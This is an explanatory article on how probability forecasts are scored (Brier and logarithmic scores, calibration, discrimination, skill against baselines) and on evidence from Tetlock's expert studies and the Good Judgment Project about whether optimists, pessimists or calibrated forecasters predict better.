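# Forecasting Track Records: Do Calibrated Predictions of Technological Change Beat Optimism and Pessimism?

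## How predictions are scored

Technological forecasting is the attempt to predict which machines, materials and methods will come into use, and when. A narrative forecast is a hopeful or gloomy story about the future with no stated probabilities, such as "robots will free us from drudgery" or "automation will empty the factory towns". A probability forecast gives the chance that a defined event will happen by a defined date, such as "there is a 30% chance that driverless taxis will carry paying passengers in Rome before the end of 2030".

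A stated probability may not tell us more about future technology than an optimistic or pessimistic story, since a good story can explain why things happen and a probability can be just a guess. To find out, we can collect old predictions, check what happened, and grade them by a rule that doesn't favour any of them in advance. Meteorologists developed many of these rules because they forecast every day and soon learn the results, and people who study slower changes have borrowed them.

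### What a claim needs before anyone can score it

A scorable prediction names an event, a date and a probability, and someone must be able to check afterwards whether the event happened. Scoring also requires a baseline, which is a simple forecast that the forecaster should beat.

The prediction "Electric cars are taking over in Italy" can't be scored, because its author could defend it against almost any sales figures. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to turn loose ideas of this kind into questions with exact criteria. One question was whether battery-electric models would account for at least 6.5% of Italy's new car registrations in November 2025. Only 1,499 of the 14,073 questions the agents drafted passed the checks for quality, ambiguity and duplication, which suggests that a first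 wording is rarely good enough.

A prediction's date matters as much as the event it describes. Without a date, a prediction can never fail, because its author can always ask for more time. The date also sets the horizon, which is the time between making a forecast and the date it concerns. A forecaster who does well when predicting three months ahead may do badly at thirty years.

A track record can include only questions with a known outcome, and determining the outcome can be difficult. Metaculus, a website where people post probabilities on public questions, has historically annulled about 8% of its questions. Bosse and colleagues estimate a rate of about 4% for their own questions. When an expert forecaster checked 100 of these by hand, three had no usable answer, one because a US government shutdown had stopped data collection. It is especially hard to confirm that an obscure event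 did not happen, because a search may find no report of it even if it did.

The need for a baseline became clear in 1884, when J. P. Finley published the results of experimental tornado forecasts for the central and eastern United States. By Finley's count, more than 95% of the forecasts were correct. But tornadoes are so rare that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have been correct even more often. Critics replied within six months, and *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) treats the episode as a founding event in the study of forecast quality.

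The usual baseline is the base rate, which is how often similar events have happened in the past. Other baselines are "no change" and "the trend continues". Base rates can be surprisingly hard to beat on questions about promises. Bosse and colleagues noticed that when a large institution had announced that it would do something, questions about whether it would do so within three months almost always resolved as "no". Someone who knew only this pattern would have predicted better than a careful reader of the announcement who believed it.

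### A hundred promises and five forecasters

Suppose companies and laboratories promise 100 new technologies for a certain year, and 40 arrive on time. An optimist had given each one a 90% chance, and a pessimist 10%. A third person, the base-rate forecaster, knew only that about four in ten such promises come true and gave each one 40%.

The commonest way to grade them is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, with an outcome of 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. For *N* forecasts *p* with outcomes *y*,

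Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*p* − *y*)²

Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1, and anyone can score 0.25 by saying 50% to everything.

The optimist's gap is 0.1 on the 40 technologies that arrived and 0.9 on the 60 that did not, so the score is (40 × 0.01 + 60 × 0.81) / 100 = 0.49. The pessimist gets 0.33 and the base-rate forecaster 0.24. The pessimist's lead over the optimist is weak evidence of judgment, because when both give every technology the same probability, their ranking depends mostly on whether more than half of the technologies arrive. If 60 had arrived instead of 40, the optimist would have scored 0.33 and the pessimist 0.49.

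Two more forecasters assess each technology individually. The discriminating forecaster gives 40 technologies an 80% chance, and 32 of them arrive. This forecaster gives the other 60 a 13.3% chance, and 8 of them arrive, for a score of 0.133. The discriminating optimist uses the same two groups but overstates their chances, giving 95% to the stronger group and 40% to the weaker one. The optimist's score is 0.185, which is much worse than the discriminating forecaster's but still better than the base-rate forecaster's.

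A forecaster's score depends on both calibration and discrimination. Calibration means that stated chances match frequencies, so that about 70% of the events given a 70% chance happen. Discrimination, which technical papers call resolution, means giving higher chances to events that happen than to events that do not. The discriminating optimist is poorly calibrated but discriminates well enough to score better than the base-rate forecaster, who is perfectly calibrated but does not discriminate at all.

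The score is named after Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) squared the gaps for "rain" and "no rain" separately and added them, so the original version runs from 0 to 2 and gives twice the figures above. Anyone comparing published records has to check which version each one uses. Brier's example had ten forecasts, with rain on three occasions. The forecasts scored 0.19 on the doubled scale, while forecasting a 30% chance of rain every time would have scored 0.42.

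### Why honesty gives the best expected score

A scoring rule is of little use if forecasters can improve their scores by stating something they do not believe. Brier complained that weather forecasters under older systems were "playing the system", because it was easier to work out how a forecast would affect their scores than to work out the weather. Under the Brier score, forecasters cannot improve their expected score by misstating their beliefs, as a few lines of algebra show.

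Let *q* be the chance that the forecaster really believes and *p* the chance that the forecaster states. With probability *q* the event happens and the penalty is (1 − *p*)². With probability 1 − *q* it does not, and the penalty is *p*². The penalty to expect is therefore

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*²

= *p*² − 2*qp* + *q*

= (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The forecaster controls only the first term of the last line, which is zero when *p* = *q* and positive otherwise. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely expects a penalty of 0.21 for reporting 70% and 0.25 for reporting 90%. The remaining term, *q*(1 − *q*), comes from uncertainty about the event itself.

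A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe. It is strictly proper if any other statement gives a worse expected score. In *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, Hoessly (2025) stresses that the Brier score is strictly proper.

Scoring by the plain gap between forecast and outcome, without squaring it, rewards exaggeration. A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely expects a penalty of 0.42 for saying 70% but only 0.30 for saying 100%. The percentage of correct yes-or-no calls, which Finley used, treats 51% and 99% as the same forecast. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, found several research papers reporting that percentage and would allow it only as a sanity check.

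*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005; published in a journal in 2007), the standard reference on the subject, shows how badly an improper score can mislead. It uses 16,015 records of sea-level pressure in the Pacific Northwest, each with five runs of a weather model made 48 hours ahead. The typical error was about 1.55 times the typical spread among the five runs, so a sensible score should have favoured a wider margin of uncertainty. Four proper scores did, and were best when the spread was multiplied by somewhere between 1.6 and 2.4. Two improper scores with some intuitive appeal were best at multipliers of 0.05 and 0.02, so they rewarded near-certainty when the original spread was already too narrow.

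### The price of a confident error

The main rival to the Brier score is the logarithmic score. The statistician I. J. Good proposed it in a lecture to the Royal Statistical Society in September 1951, printed in 1952 as *Rational Decisions* and reprinted in 1992, as a way of encouraging people to make accurate probability estimates. It looks only at the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever actually happened:

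logarithmic score = −ln(probability given to the actual outcome)

With the minus sign, a lower score is again better. Gneiting and Raftery define scores so that higher is better, while most of the more recent literature treats lower scores as better, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025).

The logarithmic score is also strictly proper, and for moderate forecasts it usually gives similar results to the Brier score. It ranks the five forecasters in the same order: 0.44 for the discriminating forecaster, 0.60 for the discriminating optimist, 0.67 for the base-rate forecaster, 0.98 for the pessimist and 1.42 for the optimist. The scores differ in how they treat forecasters who were nearly certain and wrong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a guide to fast decision-making models, compares the penalties for a 99% forecast of an event that does not happen.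 The Brier penalty is 0.98, close to its maximum of 1, while the logarithmic penalty is 4.6 and has no maximum. A 100% forecast that fails receives an infinite penalty, as *A generalisation of the signal-to-noise ratio using proper scoring rules* (2025) notes, so the forecaster's average stays infinite however accurate later forecasts are.

The choice of scoring rule can reverse a ranking. Suppose the discriminating optimist had said 99% instead of 95% for the strong pile, where 8 of the 40 technologies never arrived. The optimist's Brier score would rise only from 0.185 to 0.190, still comfortably better than the base-rate forecaster's. The logarithmic score would rise from 0.60 to 0.71, which is worse than the base-rate forecaster's 0.67.

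The two scores also penalize small errors differently. Under the Brier score, overstating a chance by five percentage points adds 0.0025 to the average penalty, whatever the true chance. *Who has the best probabilities* (2025), an analysis of luck and skill in prediction tournaments, attributes this uniformity to the score's constant second derivative. Under the logarithmic score, saying 55% when the truth is 50% adds about 0.005, and saying 10% when the truth is 5% adds more than three times as much. So the choice between the two scores matters most for rare events, where forecasters must distinguish a chance of one in twenty from one in a thousand.

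People who run tournaments sometimes try to avoid the infinite penalty by setting a floor, such as by treating every probability below 0.1% as 0.1%. *AlphaBet* (2026), a paper on training language models to forecast events, proves that a logarithmic score with such a floor is no longer proper. A forecaster who believes the chance is one in ten thousand may as well say zero, because the floor makes the penalty the same if the event happens, and zero scores slightly better if it doesn't. The Brier score needs no floor because its penalties are always finite.

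Mistakes in the official answers can also distort scores. When Bosse and colleagues had 100 questions checked by hand, they found that their automatic system had resolved four incorrectly. One such mistake on a forecast of 99.9% adds 6.9 to the total logarithmic score, and Paleka and colleagues show that constant noise of this kind can reward forecasters for keeping their probabilities away from the extremes. This is a fair reason to prefer the Brier score for old technological predictions, whose outcomes are often poorly recorded. Paleka and colleagues recommend reporting both scores, together with calibration.

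### Skill, and the choice of baseline

A Brier score of 0.10 can be good or bad, depending on the questions. If a type of event happens with frequency *b*, a person who always forecasts *b* scores *b*(1 − *b*), which is 0.25 for coin tosses and 0.0475 for events with a 5% base rate. A novice who forecasts earthquakes can therefore score far better than an expert who forecasts close elections. Gneiting and Raftery conclude that scores are directly comparable only when they refer to exactly the same set of situations.

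Averaging over mixed questions does not solve the problem. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test with 50 coin-toss questions and 50 questions about rare events. One forecaster predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the coin tosses, and averages about 0.125. Another knows only the base rate of the rare events but lowers the score on the coin-toss questions from 0.25 to 0.15, and averages about 0.10. The second forecaster's lower score ranks well ahead, although many people would value the first forecaster's ability more.

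Skill is the usual remedy. It is the improvement of a forecast over a named baseline, and for the Brier score

skill = 1 − (forecaster's score / baseline's score)

A perfect forecaster has a skill of 1, a forecaster no better than the baseline has 0, and a negative figure means that the baseline did better. Against the base rate, the discriminating forecaster has a skill of 0.44 and the optimist −1.04. Dividing by the baseline makes the score slightly improper, but the gain from gaming it becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows. Skill does not measure how useful a forecast is. The verification guide of CAWCR, an Australian centre for weather and climate research, gives the example of a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara, which can be excellent and help nobody.

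A skill score depends heavily on the choice of baseline. In *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, Siegert evaluates forecasts of average European summer temperature from 1983 to 2009, made one to three months ahead. Their error, measured in degrees using an extension of the Brier score to quantities, was 0.138. The long-run average of all summers scored 0.22, which gives the forecasts a skill of about 0.37. But that baseline was easy to beat because European summers were getting warmer. A rule that started from the previous summer scored 0.18, and against that rule the same forecasts have a skill of about 0.23.

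Siegert advises comparing a forecast with whatever one would have used if the forecast had been unavailable, and including any obvious trend in that baseline. This matters more for technology than for most subjects. If a price has fallen for thirty years, a forecaster who predicts another fall can beat a baseline of "no change" without showing any skill.

### How many questions it takes

A short record can mislead even with the right score and the right baseline. Suppose the true chance on every question is 70%, and one forecaster always says 70% while another always says 60%. The first has an expected advantage of 0.01 per question, but chance shifts the difference between their scores on a single question by about 0.09 in either direction. It takes roughly 340 independent questions for the expected advantage to reach twice its standard error, and few people have made that many dated predictions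 about technology.

The other difficulty is that outcomes are often not independent. A recession can delay dozens of products in the same year, and a forecaster who happened to expect the recession will look skilled on all of them. Paleka and colleagues point out that contests even reward people for seeking out this kind of luck. Their example is a set of questions about American politics in 2025, written before the 2024 election. An honest forecaster averages over both possible winners. A forecaster who assumes one winner and answers everything accordingly will do very badly about half the time and very well the other half, which gives a much better chance of finishing first. The winner of a forecasting contest in 2022 said openly that the aim had been to "maximize my probability of winning", and that this was different from getting each answer right. Under a proper score, honest forecasts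 give the best expected average but not necessarily the best chance of coming first, and the best record in a large field probably overstates the forecaster's skill.

### Taking the Brier score apart

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed that the Brier score splits exactly into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + uncertainty

To compute them, sort the forecasts into groups by the probability stated. Group *k* holds *n* of the *N* forecasts, all with stated probability *P*, and in that group the event happened with frequency *f*. The frequency over all *N* forecasts is *b*. Then

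calibration error = Σ (*n*/*N*)(*P* − *f*)²

discrimination = Σ (*n*/*N*)(*f* − *b*)²

uncertainty = *b*(1 − *b*)

where the sums run over the groups. Calibration error is the average squared distance between what the forecaster said and what then happened. Discrimination is the average squared distance between the groups' frequencies and the overall one, so it is large when the forecaster has managed to put the events that happen and those that do not into different piles. Uncertainty belongs to the questions, and it is the same for everyone who answers them.

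Siegert found a shorter derivation than Murphy's, and it also makes the meaning clearer. It replaces each stated probability in the record with the frequency at which the events given that probability occurred. For the discriminating optimist, every 95% becomes 80% and every 40% becomes 13.3%, which lowers the score from 0.185 to 0.133. This drop of 0.052 is the calibration error. The difference between the corrected score and the base-rate forecaster's 0.24, about 0.107, is the discrimination.

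| Forecaster | Stated chances | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score | Skill against base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 90% for all | 0.250 | 0 | 0.490 | −1.04 |
| Pessimist | 10% for all | 0.090 | 0 | 0.330 | −0.38 |
| Base-rate forecaster | 40% for all | 0 | 0 | 0.240 | 0 |
| Discriminating optimist | 95% or 40% | 0.052 | 0.107 | 0.185 | 0.23 |
| Discriminating forecaster | 80% or 13.3% | 0 | 0.107 | 0.133 | 0.44 |

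Uncertainty is 0.24 in every row, so a forecaster beats the base rate when discrimination exceeds calibration error and loses to it when discrimination is smaller. A general tilt towards optimism or pessimism shows up as calibration error. It worsens the score, but a forecaster who can tell strong candidates from weak ones can still beat the base rate despite a fair amount of this error.

Zhu and Ebert observe, in teaching material on forecast verification, that statistical correction can in principle always fix calibration but can never add discrimination. A reader who has learned that the discriminating optimist's 95% means 80% can adjust for it and then has an excellent adviser. Correcting the plain optimist changes 90% for everything to 40% for everything, which gives the reader only the base rate.

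Brier's paper gives an early real-world example using 85 forecasts of rain. It rained on 7% of the occasions when the stated chance was below 20%, and on half of those when it was 80% or more. The forecasters had some ability to tell when rain was more likely, but, as Brier remarked, they needed to adjust their scale.

This procedure requires groups large enough to give meaningful frequencies. If every forecast has a unique probability, each group has one member and a frequency of 0% or 100%. The corrected forecasts are then identical to the outcomes, and even a person who picked numbers at random appears to have perfect discrimination. To avoid this, analysts usually pool neighbouring probabilities into about ten bins, though the boundaries between bins are somewhat arbitrary.

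### Calibration alone is not accuracy

Good calibration alone does not make forecasts useful. The base-rate forecaster is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone tell which of the hundred technologies to expect. Brier wrote that good agreement between forecasts and frequencies was "not sufficient" to show how useful the forecasts were, since one also had to know how often the forecaster gave probabilities near 0% or 100%.

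Paleka and colleagues, building on an earlier argument by Eigil Rischel, give an example in which the better-calibrated forecaster is clearly less useful. Two forecasters estimate the chance that each of 100 cardinals will become pope. The first gives every cardinal 1%. Exactly one of the hundred succeeds, so the calibration is perfect. The second, who is better informed, gives 10% to each of five front-runners, one of whom wins, and about 0.5% to each of the other 95. The second forecaster's calibration is much worse, because a fifth of the 10% forecasts came true and none of the 0.5% forecasts did.

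The informed forecaster also does better on proper scores, with a Brier score of 0.0085 against the uniform forecaster's 0.0099. That gap is small only because 99 of the 100 answers are easy. The logarithmic scores are 0.032 and 0.056, respectively. The informed forecaster gave five candidates a 10% chance each, and at most one could win, so the observed frequency in that group had to be 0% or 20%. No election result could have made this forecaster look well calibrated, so some of the apparent fault comes from judging calibration on a single event.

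In real data, too, a better-calibrated forecaster can have a worse overall score, though the differences are smaller. Bosse and colleagues put their 1,499 questions to several language models and split each model's Brier score by Murphy's method. GPT-5 Mini, a 2025 OpenAI model, was slightly better calibrated than the larger GPT-5 (a calibration error of 0.015 against 0.018). But GPT-5 had better discrimination (0.076 against 0.067) and a better overall score (0.149 against 0.155).

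The problem also arises when people predict quantities or years. In *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) simulated 10,000 occasions on which four forecasters predicted a number. One forecaster knew everything that could be known on each occasion, while another always gave the long-run distribution. The standard diagram for checking calibration was essentially flat for all four, as it should be for a good forecaster. Gneiting and colleagues concluded that forecasts should be as sharp, meaning as narrowly concentrated, as calibration allows.

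Many technological predictions give a range, such as "between 2030 and 2040, with 90% confidence". The equivalent of calibration for these forecasts is coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside the stated ranges. For 90% intervals, coverage should be about 90%. A forecaster who knows nothing about the subject can still achieve this by giving extremely wide ranges nine times out of ten and an extremely narrow one the tenth time.

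Gneiting and Raftery recommend an interval score that counts the width of a range as well as its misses. In the version where lower is better, the score is the width plus a penalty for each miss. The penalty is the distance of the miss multiplied by 2/*α*, where *α* is the share of outcomes that should fall outside the range. For 90% intervals, *α* is 0.1 and the multiplier is 20. If the technology arrives in 2043, a range of 2030 to 2040 scores 10 for its width and 60 for missing by three years, for a total of 70. A wider range of 2025 to 2045 scores 20. If the technology arrives in 2035 instead, the narrower range does better, scoring 10 against 20.

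In a test of the score on 100,000 simulated predictions from each of three methods for making 95% intervals, all three methods' intervals contained between 94.9% and 95.1% of the outcomes, so their coverage was nearly identical. The best (lowest) score, 9.55, went to intervals that widened and narrowed with the real uncertainty and had an average width of 4.00. A second method, designed to give the narrowest intervals that would still reach 95%, had an average width of 3.79, but it shrank its range to a single point when the outcome was most uncertain, and it scored 10.64. The third method ignored current conditions, and its intervals had an average width of 5.45 and a score of 16.09.

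## Political experts: optimists and pessimists did equally well

Philip Tetlock, an American psychologist, spent about twenty years scoring the predictions of people who are paid for their opinions on politics and economics. Few of the questions concerned technology. But the experts ranged from "boomsters", who expected growth and progress, to "doomsters", who expected decline, so their records can be used to test whether either outlook improves accuracy.

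The project grew out of the 1980s, when liberal advisers were sure that Ronald Reagan was a dangerous idiot and conservative advisers were sure that the Soviet Union was permanent. Tetlock (2007) recalled in *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs* that when events surprised both camps, each explained its mistakes away.

Tetlock recruited 284 journalists, economists, foreign policy specialists, intelligence analysts and others. They estimated, for example, how likely it was that apartheid would end peacefully or that Quebec would leave Canada. According to Collins's teaching notes, *Expert Political Judgment*, a typical question had three possible outcomes, and experts rated each from 0 to 10. For an economic indicator, the outcomes might be a value within its recent range, above it or below it. The experts made 82,361 predictions according to *the dismal performance* (2010), but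 about 28,000 according to Tetlock's later book with the journalist Dan Gardner, quoted in Life Itself's *Notes on Tetlock and Gardner's Superforecasting*. The two totals agree if the larger one counts all three probabilities for each question.

Most questions were about events one to five years away, and most had known outcomes by 2003. Tetlock published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*.

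The weakest baseline was chance, which Tetlock pictured as a chimpanzee throwing darts at the possible answers. According to LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter review of *Expert Political Judgment*, the average expert barely beat it. Experts were no more accurate than well-informed professionals from other fields, but they beat undergraduates. LeCompte reports that the average forecaster beat or tied some simple rules, while Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, says experts lost even to a rule that predicted the recent past would continue. Both say experts did much worse than statistical models, which predicted a quantity from its own past values and those of related quantities. One reason was that people overestimated the probability that the status quo would change, and specialists did so more than outsiders.

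In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) reject the conclusion some reviewers drew from these results, that experts know no more than chimpanzees. In their summary, experts had trouble beating base rates on changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators, and specialists struggled to beat people from other fields.

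### Outlook and style of reasoning

Whether experts were on the left or the right, or were optimists or pessimists, explained little of the difference between good and bad forecasters. In the book's opening chapter, *Quantifying the Unquantifiable*, Tetlock concluded: "What experts think matters far less than how they think."

Moderates forecast better than extremists on the optimist-pessimist scale, as they did on the left-right and realist-idealist scales. Extreme optimists overestimated the chance of change for the better, and extreme pessimists overestimated the chance of change for the worse. The status quo lasted more often than either group expected.

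The tie between optimists and pessimists probably depends on the mix of questions, as the pessimist's lead did in the example of the hundred promised technologies. Tetlock's questions covered many countries and subjects, so good and bad surprises could offset each other.

Accuracy was instead related to style of reasoning, which Tetlock described with two labels from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs know one big thing and apply it everywhere, while foxes know many small things, combine ideas from different sources and expect to be wrong fairly often. According to Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, hedgehogs were more likely to say "moreover", and foxes "however".

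Foxes had both better calibration and better discrimination than hedgehogs. Their advantage in discrimination is more significant, because recalibrating the hedgehogs' forecasts afterward could not have produced it. Foxes did better on both short-range and long-range questions. Hedgehogs did especially badly on long-range questions in their own specialty, perhaps because they had more material to use in defending a theory. Even the best foxes did much worse than the statistical models.

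Tetlock also used Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, to measure whether experts changed their minds as much as they should have. Suppose an expert is 80% confident in a theory, and thinks an event has a 20% chance of happening if the theory is right and an 80% chance if a rival theory is right. If the event happens, the expert's confidence should fall to 50%. When their forecasts failed, hedgehogs moved only 19% of the required distance, which in this example would leave them 74% confident. Foxes moved 59% of the distance, which would leave them 62% confident. When their forecasts succeeded, foxes moved about as far, 60% of the distance, but hedgehogs moved 80%.

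Hedgehogs were also more popular with the media. More prominent experts tended to make more overconfident forecasts, and Begley's *Why Pundits Get Things Wrong* calls fame the best predictor of poor accuracy. Journalists may simply prefer guests who sound certain, so this doesn't show that fame damages judgment. Either way, the optimists and pessimists the public hears most are probably worse forecasters than the average expert.

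### Scenarios that add up to more than 100%

Tetlock also tested whether scenario exercises, in which people work through several stories about how events might unfold, improve predictions. Consultants often recommend these exercises as a cure for rigid thinking, so they might be expected to make hedgehogs think more like foxes.

Instead, imagining a scenario made it seem more likely. Someone might give a country a 20% chance of breaking up, then consider four ways it could happen and give each a 10% chance. Those add up to 40%, double the original estimate. If estimates for the country holding together rise in the same way, the total for all possible futures exceeds 100%. LeCompte reports that more detail made the problem worse, and that the effect was stronger for scenarios of change than for those in which things stayed the same.

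Foxes were more susceptible than hedgehogs, and experts more than outsiders. When Tetlock pointed out the contradiction, hedgehogs tended to return to their original numbers, whereas foxes moved towards those they had produced during the exercise. Limited evidence suggests that the exercises made forecasts less accurate, especially those of foxes. This is fairly direct evidence against treating a vivid story as a sign that something is likely, though planners may still value scenarios for other reasons.

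### Objections to the scoring

Tetlock tried adjusting the scores to address several complaints from hedgehogs. One was that bold forecasters deserve extra credit when they are right. Hedgehogs did predict 0% and 100% more often than foxes, but no reasonable bonus made up for their failures. Correcting for question difficulty helped both foxes and hedgehogs. Credit for near misses helped hedgehogs more, because they missed more often, but only implausibly large amounts brought their scores level with the foxes'.

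Another defence was that some experts were not really trying to be accurate, but wanted to influence events or, as one put it, to "woo dumb-ass reporters who want glib sound bites". Tetlock found that this motive was unrelated to accuracy or to whether an expert was a fox or a hedgehog. When the economist John Cochrane later defended hedgehogs, Gardner and Tetlock replied in Cato Unbound's *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (2011) that the book or a later symposium had already considered each of the arguments.

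The economist Bryan Caplan raised a different problem in *My Defense of Experts Against the Leading Expert*, arguing that the questions were "too hard for experts, and too easy for chimps". Tetlock avoided questions with obvious answers, where experts would beat random guessing by the widest margin. And a random guesser who had to invent the possible outcomes, instead of choosing among three sensible ones, would do much worse. This is a good objection to the comparison with chance, but it weakens the comparisons between foxes and hedgehogs, or between optimists and pessimists, much less, since the questions were no easier for one group than for the other.

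Bueno de Mesquita (2010), in *Judging Judgment*, accepts that experts predict badly but thinks Tetlock tested the wrong kind of expertise. Tetlock chose people for their knowledge of facts, and knowing a lot about China does not give anyone a reliable method for turning facts into forecasts. Bueno de Mesquita favours game theory models, which predict what each side will do from its interests and power. He points to hundreds of published forecasts and to contests between models to predict European Union decisions. His own model won in 1994, rivals did better in 2006, and a newer version of his model beat them when he reanalysed the 2006 data in 2011. Tetlock objected that a much-quoted success rate of 90% rested on a CIA report, and argued that such claims need to be tested in open competition. A success rate alone also lacks a baseline for comparison, as did Finley's count of correct tornado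 forecasts.

### The Good Judgment Project

The American intelligence agencies later paid for a much larger test. From 2011 to 2015 their research agency, IARPA, ran forecasting tournaments on political and economic questions, such as whether Greece would leave the eurozone. More than 25,000 people made well over a million predictions (Schoemaker and Tetlock, 2016, *Superforecasting*). Five university teams competed to produce the most accurate probabilities, including the Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock founded with the psychologist Barbara Mellers.

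The project randomly assigned volunteers to different ways of working, so it provides better evidence about causes than Tetlock's earlier study. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) covers the first two years and 199 questions. Some volunteers had about 45 minutes of training in probability, which taught them to start from base rates, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence. Some worked alone and others in teams that shared news and criticized each other's reasoning. After the first year, the project selected the five best people from each of twelve experimental conditions. These 60 "superforecasters", roughly the top 2%, then worked in five elite teams.

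The table gives average Brier scores from the second year for questions that stayed open at least a month. The scores use Brier's original scale, so answering 50% to every yes-or-no question scores 0.5.

| Group in the second year | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
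| Team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Untrained people working alone started only slightly better than they would have done by always answering 50%. In the middle two weeks, training lowered the scores of people working alone by about 8% (lower is better), and teamwork lowered the scores of untrained people by about 18%. Superforecasters scored about 32% lower than trained members of ordinary teams. These percentages are rough because people chose which questions to answer, but when Mellers and colleagues adjusted for that, training and teamwork still helped in both years.

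In the first year the project also tried training in scenarios, which helped, though less than training in probability. This seems to conflict with Tetlock's earlier exercises, but the new lessons warned people not to overpredict change or let their probabilities add up to more than 100%.

The reason the superforecasters did so well is harder to identify. Every top performer joined an elite team, so there was no group of equally good forecasters in ordinary teams for comparison. Superforecasters also worked harder, making an average of 7.8 predictions per question, against 1.6 for ordinary team members. Frequent updating makes late forecasts more accurate, but it can't explain most of the superforecasters' lead in the first week, when they scored 0.25 and trained ordinary teams scored 0.40 (lower is better).

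*The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) finds that the most accurate forecasters scored higher on tests of intelligence and political knowledge, were more open-minded and spent longer on their answers. Such tests are most useful at the beginning, because *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* finds that past performance predicts future accuracy better than the tests do once enough questions have known outcomes.

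*Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that superforecasters kept up their accuracy two years in a row. This is strong evidence of skill, because if they had done well in the first year only by luck, they should have fallen back towards the average in the second. Luck may still have played some part in their original selection, since the move to elite teams may have improved their forecasts enough to hide a decline.

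The project combined individual forecasts into one. Its best method gave forecasters different weights, discounted older predictions and pushed the result closer to 0% or 100%. The last step makes sense when people have different information. If ten people each arrive at 70% for different reasons, someone who knew all ten reasons would often be more confident than any of them. The project produced the best forecasts in each of the first two years. It also reportedly did about 30% better than intelligence analysts with access to classified information. A figure like this compares Brier scores, not the number of questions answered correctly. AI Impacts discusses the comparison with analysts in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*.

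The questions stayed open for 102 days on average and never for much more than a year. Superforecasters showed their skill on political and economic events over a few months, with regular feedback. That skill may not carry over to predicting new technologies decades away. Their later record on AI and energy questions is a separate test.

Good methods sometimes scored worse, even on short-range questions. One question from September 2011 asked whether a clash involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill a civilian by the end of the year. The best forecasters began at the base rate of about 20% and lowered their estimates as weeks passed without incident. In December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death, and the organizers counted this as a yes. Trained teams scored worse than untrained individuals (1.44 against 1.31), equivalent to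 constant forecasts of about 15% and 19%. Lowering the estimate as the deadline approached was sensible, but even a proper scoring rule penalized it here because the event happened.

### Forecasts 25 years ahead

Tetlock had also asked a few people for much longer forecasts. In 1988 and 1997, a total of 47 participants estimated the chances that particular countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered questions about secession and border changes. Tetlock and colleagues scored the forecasts after the last outcomes became known in 2022.

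Over 25 years, the answer was yes for 12% of the nuclear questions and 23% of the border questions. The table averages over all three horizons. The skill column compares each group with a forecaster who always gave the overall base rate, which nobody could have known in advance.

| Subject and group | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score (0 to 1) | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, specialists | 0.002 | 0.046 | 0.034 | 0.56 |
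| Nuclear weapons, others | 0.003 | 0.023 | 0.057 | 0.25 |
| Borders, specialists | 0.002 | 0.033 | 0.097 | 0.24 |
| Borders, others | 0.002 | 0.038 | 0.092 | 0.28 |

Specialists in nuclear weapons did much better than the other participants, almost entirely through discrimination. Their advantage didn't come just from raising alarms more often, because when they put the chance of a new nuclear power above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, against 45% for the others. On borders, specialists had no advantage, and errors grew with the forecast horizon about two and a half times as fast as they did on nuclear weapons. So expertise can help with long-range forecasts, but this may depend on the subject. Building a bomb takes years and leaves signs that a specialist can read, which may be less true of a secession.

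Many participants underestimated how much risk accumulates over time. If an event has a 10% chance of happening in five years and the risk stays constant, its chance of happening within 25 years is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Most people who began at 10% or more raised their later estimates by less than this formula requires. Anyone who predicts that an invention will arrive "by" a certain date can make the same mistake.

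The evidence is thin. Only 15 participants were nuclear specialists, and everyone answered for about one country per minute. The scale had steps of ten percentage points, so people had to round small risks to 0% or 10%, and 65% of all answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, and they attribute whatever predictability they found to "posing easy questions in a placid period of history".

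Pessimists did worse when participants in the 1997 survey estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. Those who thought nuclear deterrence was fragile gave higher probabilities, and because no such attack took place by 2022, they had worse scores than those who trusted deterrence. Nuclear specialists had put the risk over the first ten years at 5% on average, and the others at 13%. But this result depends on a single event. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that if a nuclear war had broken out between 1997 and 2007, the specialists would have scored 0.85 and the others 0.73, and those who feared that deterrence would fail would have had the better record.

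## Forecasts made for the year 2000

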